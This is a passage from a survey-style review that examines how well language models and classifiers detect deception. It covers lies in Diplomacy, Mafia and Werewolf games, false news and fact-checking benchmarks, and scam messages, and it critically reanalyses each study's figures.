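| Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | 44 | 412 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the offer with predicted moves | 5 | 29 | 15% |
| CTRL-D | 19 | 1 | 95% |

When asked directly, Llama had a d′ of about 0.26, close to the average for people judging other material. CTRL-D was far better at avoiding false accusations, but it made only 20 accusations, so its true precision could be as low as 75%. The test messages also came from the same 12 games as the training messages. On a much larger collection of games between people and CICERO, CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages with a precision of 73%. Reviewers of those games could check only whether senders kept their commitments, so some of the messages they counted as lies may have been changes of plan.

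CTRL-D also missed three quarters of the lies in the first test. The method works on lies whose payoff the game engine can calculate, but it is little help when a player only pretends to be a friend. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposed move for CICERO to evaluate. Only 286 of the 842 lies in the corpus are mainly about moves, and the others include false excuses, feigned loyalty and withheld information.

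### Whether earlier messages help

Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026), in *Looking Into The Past*, tested more directly how much context helps, using 2,384 messages from 20 games of Avalon, in which loyal players try to keep hidden traitors off their quests. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, by then an old model, judged each message alone and then with everything the players had said before it. Adding the history raised its accuracy from 37.8% to 69.5%.

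Balanced accuracy, the average of truth accuracy and lie accuracy, rose only from 52.0% to 52.5%. The improvement looks larger than that because 82% of the messages were truthful.

| | Truth accuracy | Lie accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message alone | 30% | 74% | 0.1 |
| With the preceding conversation | 79% | 26% | 0.2 |

The history made Gemini more likely to judge messages truthful but hardly any better at telling lies from truths. It would have scored higher still, at 82%, if it had judged every message truthful. Clay and colleagues suggest that a history made up mostly of truthful messages may have biased the verdicts. They also didn't prompt the model to look for contradictions or track each player's behaviour, so a better prompt might help it use the same history more effectively. The researchers themselves found the messages hard to label.

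An older study of the game Mafia shows that how a classifier uses the conversation history matters. In Mafia, the mafiosi know one another, while the bystanders don't know anyone else's role. The mafia kills a bystander each night, and each day everyone talks and votes one player out. For *Putting the Con in Context*, Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022) recruited 460 people to play by text chat and analysed 44 games. A standard classifier did better when it was given only the suspect's own messages than when it was given the whole game. But two other methods, which used earlier messages as context for each new one, beat the standard classifier. With so few games to learn from, a classifier that processes everything at once probably has trouble picking out the relevant parts.

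### Finding the mafia

Yoo and Kim (2024), in *Finding deceivers in social context with large language models*, gave GPT-4 31 partial transcripts from 15 of these games and asked it to name the two mafiosi. It got at least one right in 25 transcripts (81%). Their random baseline scored 33%, but it chose from 12 players and the games averaged fewer than ten, so a fairer figure is about 39%.

When GPT-4 had to pick one living player, it was right 45% of the time, compared with about 30% for the bystanders' votes. With only 31 transcripts, the 45% figure has a margin of error of about 18 points. GPT-4 also saw the result of each day's vote, which the players couldn't know when they voted. The result is encouraging for GPT-4 but doesn't establish that it did better than the players.

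Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, used a similar test to see whether models deceive better than people. They had GPT-4o play 35 ten-player games against copies of itself, then gave those transcripts and 28 of the human games to GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo read each game up to the end of each day and named two suspects each time. Chance levels are in brackets.

| | Games played by models | Games played by people |
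|---|---|---|
| At least one mafioso named | 52.3% (37.8%) | 58.6% (40.3%) |
| Both mafiosi named | 8.1% (2.2%) | 12.6% (2.6%) |
| Share of accusations that were right | 30% (20%) | 36% (21%) |

The detector beat chance, but about two in three of its accusations were against innocent players. It also sometimes reasoned badly. In one game it accused both Elliot and River of being mafiosi and cited Elliot's vote against River as evidence, although mafiosi have good reason not to vote against each other.

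Part of its success may have required no lie detection. The transcripts reveal who died at night, and the mafia kills only bystanders. Ruling out those victims and guessing at random among the other players would name at least one mafioso in about 43% of the model-played transcripts, up from 37.8% without ruling anyone out. In Ibraheem and colleagues' collection of human games, 72 of the 421 players never said anything, and 69 of those were bystanders. Ruling out silent players would raise the chance level for a typical human game to about 46%.

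Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than people because the detector found them less often, but the evidence is too weak to support this. The six-point gap is smaller than its standard error, even if overlapping transcripts of the same game count as independent. It also reverses on day four, when the detector named a mafioso in seven of nine model-played transcripts and five of eight human ones. The games differ in other ways, including message length, with models writing about 110 words per message and people writing six. A mafioso's chance of detection also depends partly on how the innocent players behave. If GPT-4o sounds much the same in either role, its mafiosi will be hard to pick out whether or not they lie well.

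### Choosing between two accusers

Costa and Vicente (2025) reduced the game Mafia to a single decision in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*. The three players left after the first night are a mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager who doesn't know either player's role. They talk for two rounds and then vote. Usually the detective and the mafioso accuse each other, and the villager has to choose which one to believe. A guess has a 50% chance of being right.

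Across 14,000 games between ten models, xAI's small Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, choosing correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model in general, was right 50.6% of the time. In one game, it told the detective that it found her certainty compelling and was leaning towards believing her, then voted her out. Irrelevant details also affected the votes. Detectives did seven percentage points better when they spoke last, and players named Bob did about two points better than players named Diana.

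Costa and Vicente found that a simple formula predicts how often the mafia wins. If p is the mafia's probability of winning, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. A villager with a v of zero votes at random. The researchers call v detection ability, but in their formula a higher v helps the villager only when the detective is more convincing than the mafioso, and makes the villager wrong more often when the mafioso is more convincing. So v partly measures how readily a model follows the more convincing speaker, who in these games was usually telling the truth.

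Studies of several games report that models are better at deceiving than at detecting deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as especially common among reasoning models. But a game's rules can favor one side, so a high win rate for deceivers doesn't by itself show that a model is better at lying than at catching lies.

### Testing the role label

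Most of these studies count a player as deceptive because of their role. Kao and colleagues even define everything a mafioso says as a lie. But Ibraheem and colleagues note that players with deceptive roles often say true things and that players with honest roles can say false ones. A mafioso who says "Hello", or correctly reports how someone voted, isn't deceiving anyone with those words. Role labels are therefore poor ground truth for judging a single message, though they may be adequate for finding the mafioso.

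In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) tried to label individual statements. Language models played 100 games of Werewolf, a version of Mafia, with two werewolves, four villagers, a Seer who can inspect other players' roles and a Doctor who can protect them. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players recorded whether they thought it was and how suspicious they were.

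The published figures need caution because they contradict one another. For instance, the summary gives 7,320 statements, while the detailed results cover 324. The counts of players' verdicts imply that they flagged 57% of the statements that speakers had marked as deceptive and 44% of those marked as honest. The false-positive rate ranged from 37% to 51% depending on the role. Precision was about 77%, but flagging at random would have achieved about 72%, because speakers had marked that share of the judged statements as deceptive. The AUC was 0.55 to 0.58 across roles, about the same as the 0.56 for people judging strangers.

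The self-labels also show that a player's role is weak evidence of whether a statement is deceptive. Werewolves marked 76% of their statements as deceptive, and villagers, an honest role, marked 71%. Labels based on role would have contradicted the self-labels for about 61% of the statements. Much of this mismatch may come from the self-labels, since the instructions counted leaving out relevant information as deception and many villagers reported hedging or cautious omissions. A model that is asked after every remark whether it was being deceptive may also say yes too readily. Either way, the players' suspicion was a poor guide to who was on which side. The Doctor, another honest role, attracted more suspicion on average (61%) than the werewolves did (53%).

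Clay and colleagues trained three classifiers on the human Mafia games, labelling every mafioso's message as deceptive, then tested them on Avalon messages that had been labelled individually. Balanced accuracy was between 47% and 50%, and without the game history all three classified essentially every message as truthful. The change of game may partly explain the poor results, but training on role labels did not help the classifiers identify which Avalon messages were lies.

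Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, examined what classifiers learn from such labels, using 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models. The games include honest players with special powers as well as ordinary villagers. One classifier separated the wolves from the villagers with 88% accuracy. The same kind of classifier separated the honest special players from the villagers with 90% accuracy, although both groups are on the same side. It had evidently learned how players talk in different roles, since a Seer reports inspections, which villagers can't make.

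To reduce this problem, Cui and colleagues compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers. Five language models, each shown two labelled examples from each side, identified the speaker's side from a single utterance with 61% to 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so the two roles do sound somewhat different. Wolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty than villagers did. They also appeared more emotional, but nearly all of that difference came from one word, *tai* ("too"), as in calling two matching reports too much of a coincidence.

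Nobody checked whether any of these utterances was true. Wolves also have different goals and know who their teammates are, which could change how they speak even when they are truthful. Cui and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence about roles, not lying, and warn against using them to detect lies.

### From games to ordinary conversation

Mafia players know that someone will lie, whereas people in ordinary conversation start from trust, as truth-default theory describes. *The evolution of deception* builds this trust into a model of a society in which deceivers succeed more easily when trust is high. Detecting lies in Mafia leaves out the hardest part of the everyday task, deciding whether there is any reason for suspicion. GPT-4-Turbo's instructions stated that each game had two mafiosi and required it to name two players, so it would have accused two people even in a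 group of ten honest ones.

Lying in a game also differs from lying in everyday life. Players have permission to deceive, and they mostly risk losing the game and some reputation, as *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* observes of game corpora in general. They may lie more calmly than someone deceiving a spouse or an employer, and more skilfully, because experienced players get regular practice.

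Diplomacy resembles ordinary dealings more closely than Mafia does. Its players mostly tell the truth, depend on one another for hours or weeks, and choose when a lie is worth the risk. The prompted model did badly under those conditions, flagging nearly half of all messages. CTRL-D did well because CICERO had learned from a great deal of play what each side stood to gain. No comparable engine exists for a house sale or a quarrel between business partners. A judge could still ask who gains from being believed in those cases and in scam conversations, but would have to estimate the answer from much poorer information.

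Poor results in games are probably more informative about ordinary conversation than good ones, because the judges had clear rules and known motives and still often did little better than chance. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may reason about motives much better. A fairer test would use Mafia games in which the number of mafiosi varies and is sometimes zero, without telling the detector how many there are. The detector would have to decide whether anyone was lying before deciding who, and the games without a liar would show how often it makes false accusations.

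## False news and misleading social-media posts

Researchers who study news and social media seldom know what a writer believed, so most of what they call fake news detection tests whether a claim is false or comes from an unreliable outlet.

### What fact-checkers' labels record

LIAR, one of the standard datasets, labels statements by their accuracy, not by whether the speaker lied. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, collected its 12,836 short statements from PolitiFact, a US website whose editors rate political claims on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire". The statements come from speeches, debates, advertisements and Facebook posts, and average about 18 words. Wang checked a sample of the editors' analyses and mostly agreed with their ratings, so the labels are good evidence of accuracy.

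PolitiFact's ratings are much weaker evidence of intent to deceive than of falsehood. PolitiFact gave its worst rating, "pants on fire", to a headline about newly elected Republican senators pledging to abolish food stamps. The story came from a website that quietly describes itself as satire, and more than 115,000 social-media users passed it on. PolitiFact's explanation was that these users had fallen for it, so the rating doesn't show that they meant to deceive anyone.

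PolitiFact also rates whether politicians have changed their positions. Wang merged these ratings into the truth scale, counting a complete reversal as "false", even though people can sincerely change their minds. Other datasets, such as NELA-GT-2018, rate whole outlets, so an honest reporter's article at an unreliable site gets the same label as a colleague's invented story.

Samaradiwakara and colleagues include LIAR in their benchmark of deception detection, counting claims rated "half true" or above as truthful and the rest as deceptive. The best fine-tuned classifier had an F1 of 63.7 and GPT-4o reached 64.3. It is apparently hard to tell from the wording of an 18-word claim whether it is correct. When GPT-4o was given no examples, reasoning before answering raised its score from 60.2 to 64.3 on LIAR but lowered it from 59.6 to 49.6 on hotel reviews. That difference makes sense if LIAR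 is a test of facts, since a model can reason about whether a political claim fits facts from its training data.

### Judging by style

A model can judge a news item by its writing style, by what the model learned in training, or by evidence it looks up. Style helps only while true and false news are written differently, and anyone who can imitate a news report can remove that difference.

A classifier can also learn the wrong difference between real and fake news. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023), Su, Zhuo and colleagues trained ten detectors, all small language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, on real and fake articles by people and fake articles by ChatGPT. They then tested the detectors on articles of each kind and on real articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on celebrity news,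 from the worst detector to the best.

| | Written by people | Written or paraphrased by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 80–93 | 24–58 |
| Fake news | 56–78 | 98–100 |

The detectors caught nearly all of ChatGPT's fakes, but they also rejected much of the real news that ChatGPT had paraphrased, and they accepted as real between a fifth and nearly half of the fakes written by people. Every ChatGPT article in the training data was fake, so a detector could classify those articles correctly just by recognising ChatGPT's style. When Su and colleagues added paraphrased real news to the training data, the detectors accepted 89% to 95% of such articles and caught 6 to 13 percentage points more of the fakes written by people. The bias came largely from the mix of training articles. A detector with the original training would probably flag an accurate report that a journalist had polished with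 a chatbot.

In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) had three language models paraphrase both the true and the false items in a collection about COVID-19. All 17 detectors they tested were less accurate on the paraphrases, by about one to seven percentage points. Paraphrasing had no consistent effect on the LIAR dataset. Detectors had to choose between six ratings there, and their accuracy was mostly between 21% and 28%.

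Das and Dodge conclude that detectors do worse on machine-paraphrased news, while the detectors Su and colleagues tested easily identified machine-written fakes. The results are compatible because Das and Dodge paraphrased both true and false items, so machine style didn't indicate which items were false. Neither study suggests that falsehoods from a language model are easier or harder to detect in general.

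False alarms are also a problem with human-written real news. The detector with the best overall score on celebrity news flagged about 7% of real articles and caught 68% of human-written fakes. If one article in fifty were fake, about 84% of the articles it flagged would be real. On a smaller collection of political news, individual detectors flagged between 9% and 70% of real articles.

### Judging from memory

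Large language models can recognise some false claims because their training data covered the subject. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Given about 6,100 claims, the models had to match PolitiFact's rating of each claim on its six-point scale, or answer that they didn't have enough information.

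Standard models without search had a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3, compared with around 0.15 for random guessing. Reasoning models weren't consistently better. Those that improved on the standard models gained only 0.06 on average, and one Google model scored 0.03 lower. The rating scale is part of the difficulty, because the line between "mostly true" and "half true" is a matter of editorial judgment. Earlier work that DeVerna and colleagues cite found that GPT-3 was right nearly 70% of the time when choosing only between true and false. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may have retained more from training.

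*RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70% on claims from before 2024 to 49% on claims from 2025. Missing knowledge is the obvious explanation, since a model's training data can't include later events, but recent claims may also differ in subject or difficulty. *Test of Time* (2025) found that models' scores on other benchmarks also fell for questions from after their training, but the drop disappeared when a language model rewrote the questions without changing the underlying solutions. The size of such a drop therefore depends partly on how researchers write the questions.

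### Judging from evidence

Web search can fill gaps in a model's knowledge, if the model finds the right pages. In DeVerna and colleagues' test, search raised macro F1 by 0.50 for GPT-4o and by 0.35 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it, and almost never cited a page.

Much of GPT-4o's improvement may have come from finding answers that were already published. In 46% of its fact-checks, it linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim. This helps someone who wants to know whether a professional has already checked a rumour, but it is poor evidence of how well the model would handle a rumour that nobody has checked.

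DeVerna and colleagues also gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles, each ending with PolitiFact's verdict. This raised the best macro F1 to 0.90. The article about the claim was among the three closest matches 96% of the time, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying the verdict. The experiment therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that models can work out the right rating when they have good information. Removing the verdicts would show how well the models can weigh the evidence themselves.

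In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on news that was still developing. They gathered 737 news events from November 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 4,392 claims about them, which people then checked. About a third were real, a third fake and a third ambiguous. Models judged each claim using only the information available three days before the event, on the day, or three days afterwards. When the evidence wasn't enough to settle a claim, the correct answer was "ambiguous". The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last row shows the score for answering "ambiguous" every time.

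| | Three days before | On the day | Three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.4 | 78.5 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7 | 66.9 | 69.4 |
| Always "ambiguous" | 84.2 | 36.4 | 33.9 |

Before the event, GPT-5.2 usually withheld judgment when it should have, whereas Llama 3.3 gave a definite verdict on most claims that nobody could yet verify. None of the 18 models tested beat a constant answer of "ambiguous" at that stage. But GPT-5.2 identified some of the claims that the early evidence could settle, and its macro F1 was 64, compared with about 30 for the constant answer.

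Once evidence was available, even the best models were wrong about nearly one claim in five. Qwen3-235B had the highest overall average, 72.4%, but that average includes a condition in which models lost marks for not predicting how a claim would turn out. The test is also a weak measure of deliberate deception, because a model invented the false claims and nobody tried to spread them.

People can also fabricate sources to mislead a model. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models fabricated support for false claims, and the models' credibility ratings for those claims rose by 93% on average.

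### Test claims that models already know

As with the hotel reviews, a model's training data may include the items in a news benchmark, or facts that show whether they are true. Researchers call this contamination. PolitiFact has published its verdicts since 2007 and LIAR has been public since 2017, so any recent model may have been trained on both. To avoid this problem, researchers often test only claims published after a model's training ended.

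He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, examined whether this works, using 901 claims that fact-checkers had assessed in the last three months of 2025. They asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, to write a fact-check of each claim from memory. They then compared the evidence in it with the evidence in the professional fact-check:

s = (1/n) × [f(e₁, m₁) + … + f(eₙ, mₙ)]

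Here n is the number of pieces of evidence in the professional article, eᵢ is one of those pieces, and mᵢ is the piece from the model's article that the researchers paired with it. The function f measures how similar the two are, and the researchers chose the pairs that gave the highest total. A high score means the model could supply much of the evidence without looking anything up.

Between 17% and 29% of the claims, depending on the model, scored above the threshold on all three of the researchers' similarity measures. Some of these claims were old news. One claim from December 2025, that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, referred to Scarborough in 2022. Others were new but easy to settle with old facts. Anyone who knows that Barron Trump was born in 2006 and that US senators must be at least 30 can reject a claim that he is running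 for the Senate in 2028.

He and colleagues also count the second kind as contamination, which is debatable because applying background knowledge to a new claim is part of a fact-checker's job. Using that knowledge distorts the score only if the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model finds fresh evidence.

The researchers then let the models search the web and compared their verdicts on familiar and unfamiliar claims. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a macro F1 of 61% on familiar claims and 50% on unfamiliar ones, the largest gap among the six models. GPT-5.2 scored 58% and 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. On 154 claims that were unfamiliar to every model, none had a macro F1 above 56%. Their accuracy ranged from 49% to 64%, below the 68% they would have reached by answering "refuted" every time.

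These figures probably exaggerate the effect of memory. The method removes claims for which a model's unaided account resembled the professional one, so it removes easy claims along with remembered ones. It may also keep claims that the models have wrong information about. The two similarity measures that the researchers checked against human judgments of contamination agreed with those judgments only 76% and 82% of the time.

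In LiveFact, Xu and colleagues replace the names in a claim and its evidence with invented ones, such as "Wannetta" for "Trump", and check whether the model's verdict changes. A model that relies on the evidence should give the same verdict both times. This method compares each claim with a renamed version of itself instead of with a different claim, although a strange name could itself make a claim seem less plausible.

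### Satire and opinion

Satirists write false things without expecting readers to believe them, so satire isn't deceptive. Sharing it as news is deceptive only if the person sharing it knows it is satire. A detector that only compares the text with the facts would flag it in every case. Opinions raise a different difficulty, because fact-checkers mostly don't check them and datasets of checked claims contain few of them.

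None of the evaluations above gives a separate false-alarm rate for satire or opinion, so it is unclear how often a detector would wrongly flag a joke or an angry editorial in an ordinary news feed. Researchers could measure this fairly easily by running a detector on articles from known satirical sites and on signed opinion pieces. Such errors could harm readers as well as the flagged author, because inaccurate fact-checks can make people worse at judging headlines, according to earlier work that DeVerna and colleagues cite.

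### One president's tweets

Fact-checkers' labels might reveal something about deceit if they cover many statements by one person. Van Der Zee, Poppe and colleagues (2021), in *A Personal Model of Trumpery*, studied tweets from Donald Trump's account during his first term as US president. They labelled a tweet incorrect if The Washington Post had found a factual error in it, and correct otherwise. After removing retweets and long quotations, they had 469 tweets from February to April 2018, 30% of them incorrect.

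The researchers compared the two groups on 103 measures, mostly LIWC word categories, and 36 differed significantly. Incorrect tweets were longer, averaging 40 words against 31, and had more negations, anger words and uses of "they". A statistical model using 13 of these measures classified 484 tweets from the three preceding months. It flagged 68% of the incorrect tweets and 25% of the correct ones as incorrect, for a d′ of about 1.2 and an overall accuracy of 74%.

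That is impressive for a method that only counts words and symbols, but it would not be enough for automatic labelling. Only 23% of the tweets in the second set were incorrect, so labelling every tweet as correct would have been right 77% of the time. Fewer than half of the tweets the model flagged contained an error. Van Der Zee and colleagues suggest a more realistic use, which is helping fact-checkers decide what to look at first.

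The personal model was five percentage points more accurate than the best of 24 general models from earlier studies. The researchers kept each general model's list of cues but recalculated the weights from the same 469 tweets. Because every model was trained on this writer's tweets, the five-point gap measures the benefit of choosing cues to suit him. About two of the five points came from counting the @ symbol, which researchers modelling other kinds of text had no reason to include. Tweet length alone gave 64% accuracy.

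The model predicted factual error. Inferring deceit from this assumes that honest mistakes shouldn't affect a person's wording, because someone who is sincerely wrong feels no different from someone who is right. By this argument, if incorrect tweets consistently differ in wording from correct ones, the writer probably knew they were incorrect.

Correct and incorrect tweets may also differ in subject, which is the study's weak point. A tweet that thanks supporters or wishes people a happy Easter is unlikely to contain a factual error, and opinions counted as correct because The Washington Post didn't check them. Correct tweets contained more religious words, exclamation marks and mentions of other accounts. Leaving out either tweet length or the topic-related measures lowered accuracy by four or five points. The model still did better than chance, so neither explains the whole result.

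Even after controlling for subject, the errors could be predictable and still be honest mistakes. Someone might be wrong mostly about topics that make them angry, and also write about those topics at greater length. A stronger test would use only tweets that make checkable claims, and compare first-time errors with false claims the president repeated after a public correction. Repetition wouldn't prove deceit, since people often disbelieve corrections, but it would be better evidence of what he knew than the error alone.

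## Scam messages from real inboxes and conversations

Someone who sends a fake delivery notice knows there is no parcel, so scams rarely raise the doubts about whether the writer meant to deceive that come with false news. Scams can also be easier to recognise than other lies, because a scammer eventually has to ask for something.

### What gives a scam away

A scam works only if the reader does something, such as paying a fee, entering a password or moving to another app. A judge can therefore ask whether a genuine sender would make that request, without looking for signs of lying in the wording. The message often also contains details the judge can check, such as a link, a phone number or a company name.

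Scammers also reuse scripts. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected 175,430 reported scams from four Reddit forums where people post screenshots of messages they have received. One script, about a parcel stuck in a warehouse because of an incomplete address, appeared 2,646 times with little changed except the name of the postal service. But scripts this rigid made up less than 5% of the collection.

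Delivery scammers try to get the reader to click a link straight away. In other scams, including fake romances and many fake jobs, the scammer first tries only to get a reply. A wrong-number scam opens with a friendly text that seems meant for someone else. It contains no link or request, and an honest person who had mistyped a number could send the same words, so no judge could reliably tell the two apart from the opening alone.

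In a conversational scam, the evidence of deception comes late. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes how a scammer builds trust over weeks or months, then casually mentions a profitable investment, often with a fake trading website to back it up. By then the victim may find a request for money believable that would have seemed absurd from a stranger. The request is often suspicious because of where it comes in the conversation.

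The lack of a warning from a link checker is weak evidence that a link is safe. Lu and colleagues looked up 31,288 links from the reported scams on VirusTotal, a service that combines results from more than 70 security products. VirusTotal had never analysed 22,344 of them, and no product had flagged 64% of the rest. Some of the links lead to ordinary sites such as Google, so a perfect checker wouldn't flag them all.

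### ScamBenchmark and its third label

*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScamBenchmark, a set of 2,742 real items from Reddit, Google Images and workers on Mechanical Turk. Annotators labelled 1,295 of them scams, 645 clean and 802 uncertain. "Uncertain" means that even an expert couldn't classify the message without more information, such as the sender's address.

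Nine models chose among the same three labels. OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate model without examples, at 64.1%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 65.3% after seeing ten labelled examples. Answering "scam" every time would have scored 47%. The table shows where o1 made errors.

| Annotators' label | Items | Share that o1 labelled the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Scam | 1,295 | 92% |
| Clean | 645 | 58% |
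| Uncertain | 802 | 23% |

Nearly two thirds of o1's errors were on the uncertain items. Without those items, its score would be about 81%. Some of these errors may not be real, since each uncertain message was presumably either a scam or not, and o1 may have been right about many of the 350 or more that it called scams. On these items, the benchmark measures whether a model agrees with the annotators about how much evidence is enough to make a judgment.

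The result for clean messages is more worrying. The published scores imply that o1 called between 10% and 42% of them scams. The exact share is unknown because o1 could also answer "uncertain", and the scores don't separate those answers from "scam" answers.

Smaller models labelled far more messages as scams. Llama 3 8B recognised 98.5% of scams but accepted only 2% of clean messages as clean. When the prompt listed twelve common signs of a scam, it accepted 65% of clean messages and still caught 81.5% of scams. A list of suspicious features didn't help Mistral-7B in this way in the DeFaBel experiments, where it still labelled nearly every argument deceptive when it reasoned before answering. The lists may explain the difference, since most genuine messages don't offer a prize or ask for an unusual form of payment, whereas most persuasive arguments sound certain.

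Topcuoglu and colleagues also fine-tuned the small language model BERT on 1,200 of the items. It scored 59% on a balanced test set from the same collection, close to the large models' scores. A security company then ran it on 59,991 messages of its own, and it scored 39%, below the 52% it would have scored by answering "scam" every time. Llama 3.1 70B, which had no training for the task, scored about 60% on the company's messages and 61% on ScamBenchmark. Classifiers trained to detect other kinds of deception also did badly on texts from elsewhere.

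All nine prompted models date from 2024 or earlier, so a score near 65% is a poor guide to how models from late 2026 would score. A newer model might not score much higher, because much of the score depends on agreeing with the annotators about doubtful messages.

### Which scams the models miss

Lu and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. They gave each model the text of a reported scam and asked in one plain sentence whether it looked like a scam, as a worried recipient might. To measure false alarms, they used a collection of more than 230,000 everyday chat messages.

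GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. Llama 3.3, an older model that anyone can download, missed 6.9% and flagged only 0.5% of the everyday chat. Every model did worst on wrong-number scams, and romance scams were also hard. The models recognised fake postal notices and demands for unpaid road tolls much better. In ScamBenchmark, o1 likewise caught 120 of 121 package-delivery scams. It also caught 14 of 15 romance scams there, probably because people tend to post a screenshot after the scammer has asked for something.

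Scams that begin with a conversation are also growing faster in the Reddit data, at about 100% a year compared with 57% for those that rely on a link. Much of that growth comes from romance scams, which jumped from 2,050 reports in 2024 to 39,162 in 2025. Such a sudden change may partly reflect what people chose to post.

Lu and colleagues count every reported message as a scam, so some of the models' recorded misses may be correct judgements. ScamBenchmark's annotators were less sure about posts from one of the same forums. Of 1,270 posts filed under "Is this a scam?", they judged 56% to be scams, 9% clean and 34% uncertain. Those posts are probably more doubtful than most, since many people post scams they have already recognised, but a model that accepts a reported wrong-number text as innocent will still sometimes be right.

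GPT-5 gave no verdict on 6,149 of the scam messages (3.5% of the total, reported in the paper as nearly 4%) because the commercial service the researchers used to access it rejected the messages' content as inappropriate. A recipient who asked about one of these messages would get no warning. If the 18.8% miss rate doesn't already include them, GPT-5 failed to flag about 22% of the scams.

Mistral Fraud, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned to detect fraud using invented transcripts, had the highest false-positive rate, flagging 60.2% of the everyday chat. Lu and colleagues don't report its precision as a number, but the false-positive rate limits how high it could be. If one message in fifty were a scam and the model caught every scam, only about 3% of its flags would be correct. The same calculation gives Llama 3.3 a precision of about 79%.

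Llama 3.3 would probably do worse in a real inbox. Everyday chat seldom mentions parcels, tolls or locked accounts, so it doesn't test whether a model can tell a genuine bank alert from a fake one.

### When to warn

Identifying a scam is of little use once the money is gone. Kim, Gim and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System*, a study involving the Korean National Police, note that scammers often withdraw the money before a bank can freeze the account. A detector may have even less time, because many scammers move the conversation to WhatsApp or Telegram, where it may not have access to the messages.

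A detector that warns in the first few messages has little evidence to go on. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) points out that customer-service conversations begin with greetings and identity checks, and its detector withholds judgment until diagnostic evidence appears. *PreScam* (2026) tested current models on 11,573 user-reported conversational scams and found that they have difficulty recognising when that happens. They picked up some cues but struggled to follow how the risk grew from one message to the next.

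Adnan and colleagues built a system that checks a conversation for scams more often when the threat seems higher. After the first three messages, a language model summarises the conversation, compares who the sender claims to be with who they appear to be, and sets a threat level. It repeats these steps every five messages if it sees no threat and every two if the threat is high. The running summary lets it notice when the sender contradicts a much earlier claim, without rereading the whole chat. The system judged 97.8% of 278 test conversations correctly.

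*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models intervened in time in 300 invented conversations about renting a home, 240 of them labelled scams and 60 legitimate. Models saw each conversation a little at a time and chose at up to five points whether to let it continue, advise the renter to verify something, warn them, or stop. The last three choices counted as interventions, and an intervention was in time if it came before the contact asked the renter to upload documents and pay a fee.

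| Model | Interventions in scams (of 240) | In time | Interventions in legitimate conversations (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 50 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 120 | 120 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 133 | 133 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 231 | 231 | 1 |

Qwen never intervened. Llama intervened in 24% of the scams and 32% of the legitimate conversations, so its warnings were no use to the renter. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only 2026 model in the test, did much better than the others. Apart from Llama, every model that intervened in a scam did so in time, so the main failure was not intervening at all.

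The models intervened less when they saw the whole conversation at once. Claude then intervened in 174 of the scams and GPT-4o in 67, and no model intervened in a legitimate conversation. Part of the reason must be that a model watching live gets several chances to object. Repeated checks also give it more chances to be wrong. If each check has a probability f of flagging a legitimate conversation, and the checks are independent, then

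P(at least one false alarm in n checks) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate per check, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 5% after five checks and 33% after 40. Real checks on the same conversation aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. But a detector that monitors a friendship for months still needs a far lower false-alarm rate per check than one that checks a single text.

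The intervention rates are not quite the same as lie accuracy, because some of the "scams" may not involve deception. In the one scenario that Xu and colleagues print in full, a contact named Maya Chen handles an application for a flat. One of the four scam versions sends the renter's money to an unauthorised website, but in the other three the fee goes through the leasing company's official site. In one of those three, Maya's team isn't responsible for the flat, and in another she says the application has final approval when the company's records don't support this. A real employee could make either mistake honestly.

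GPT-4.1 mini intervened in 50% of the 240 scams. It intervened in all 60 cases with an unauthorised website, which were the ones where the payment itself was going to the wrong place, but in only 60 of the other 180.

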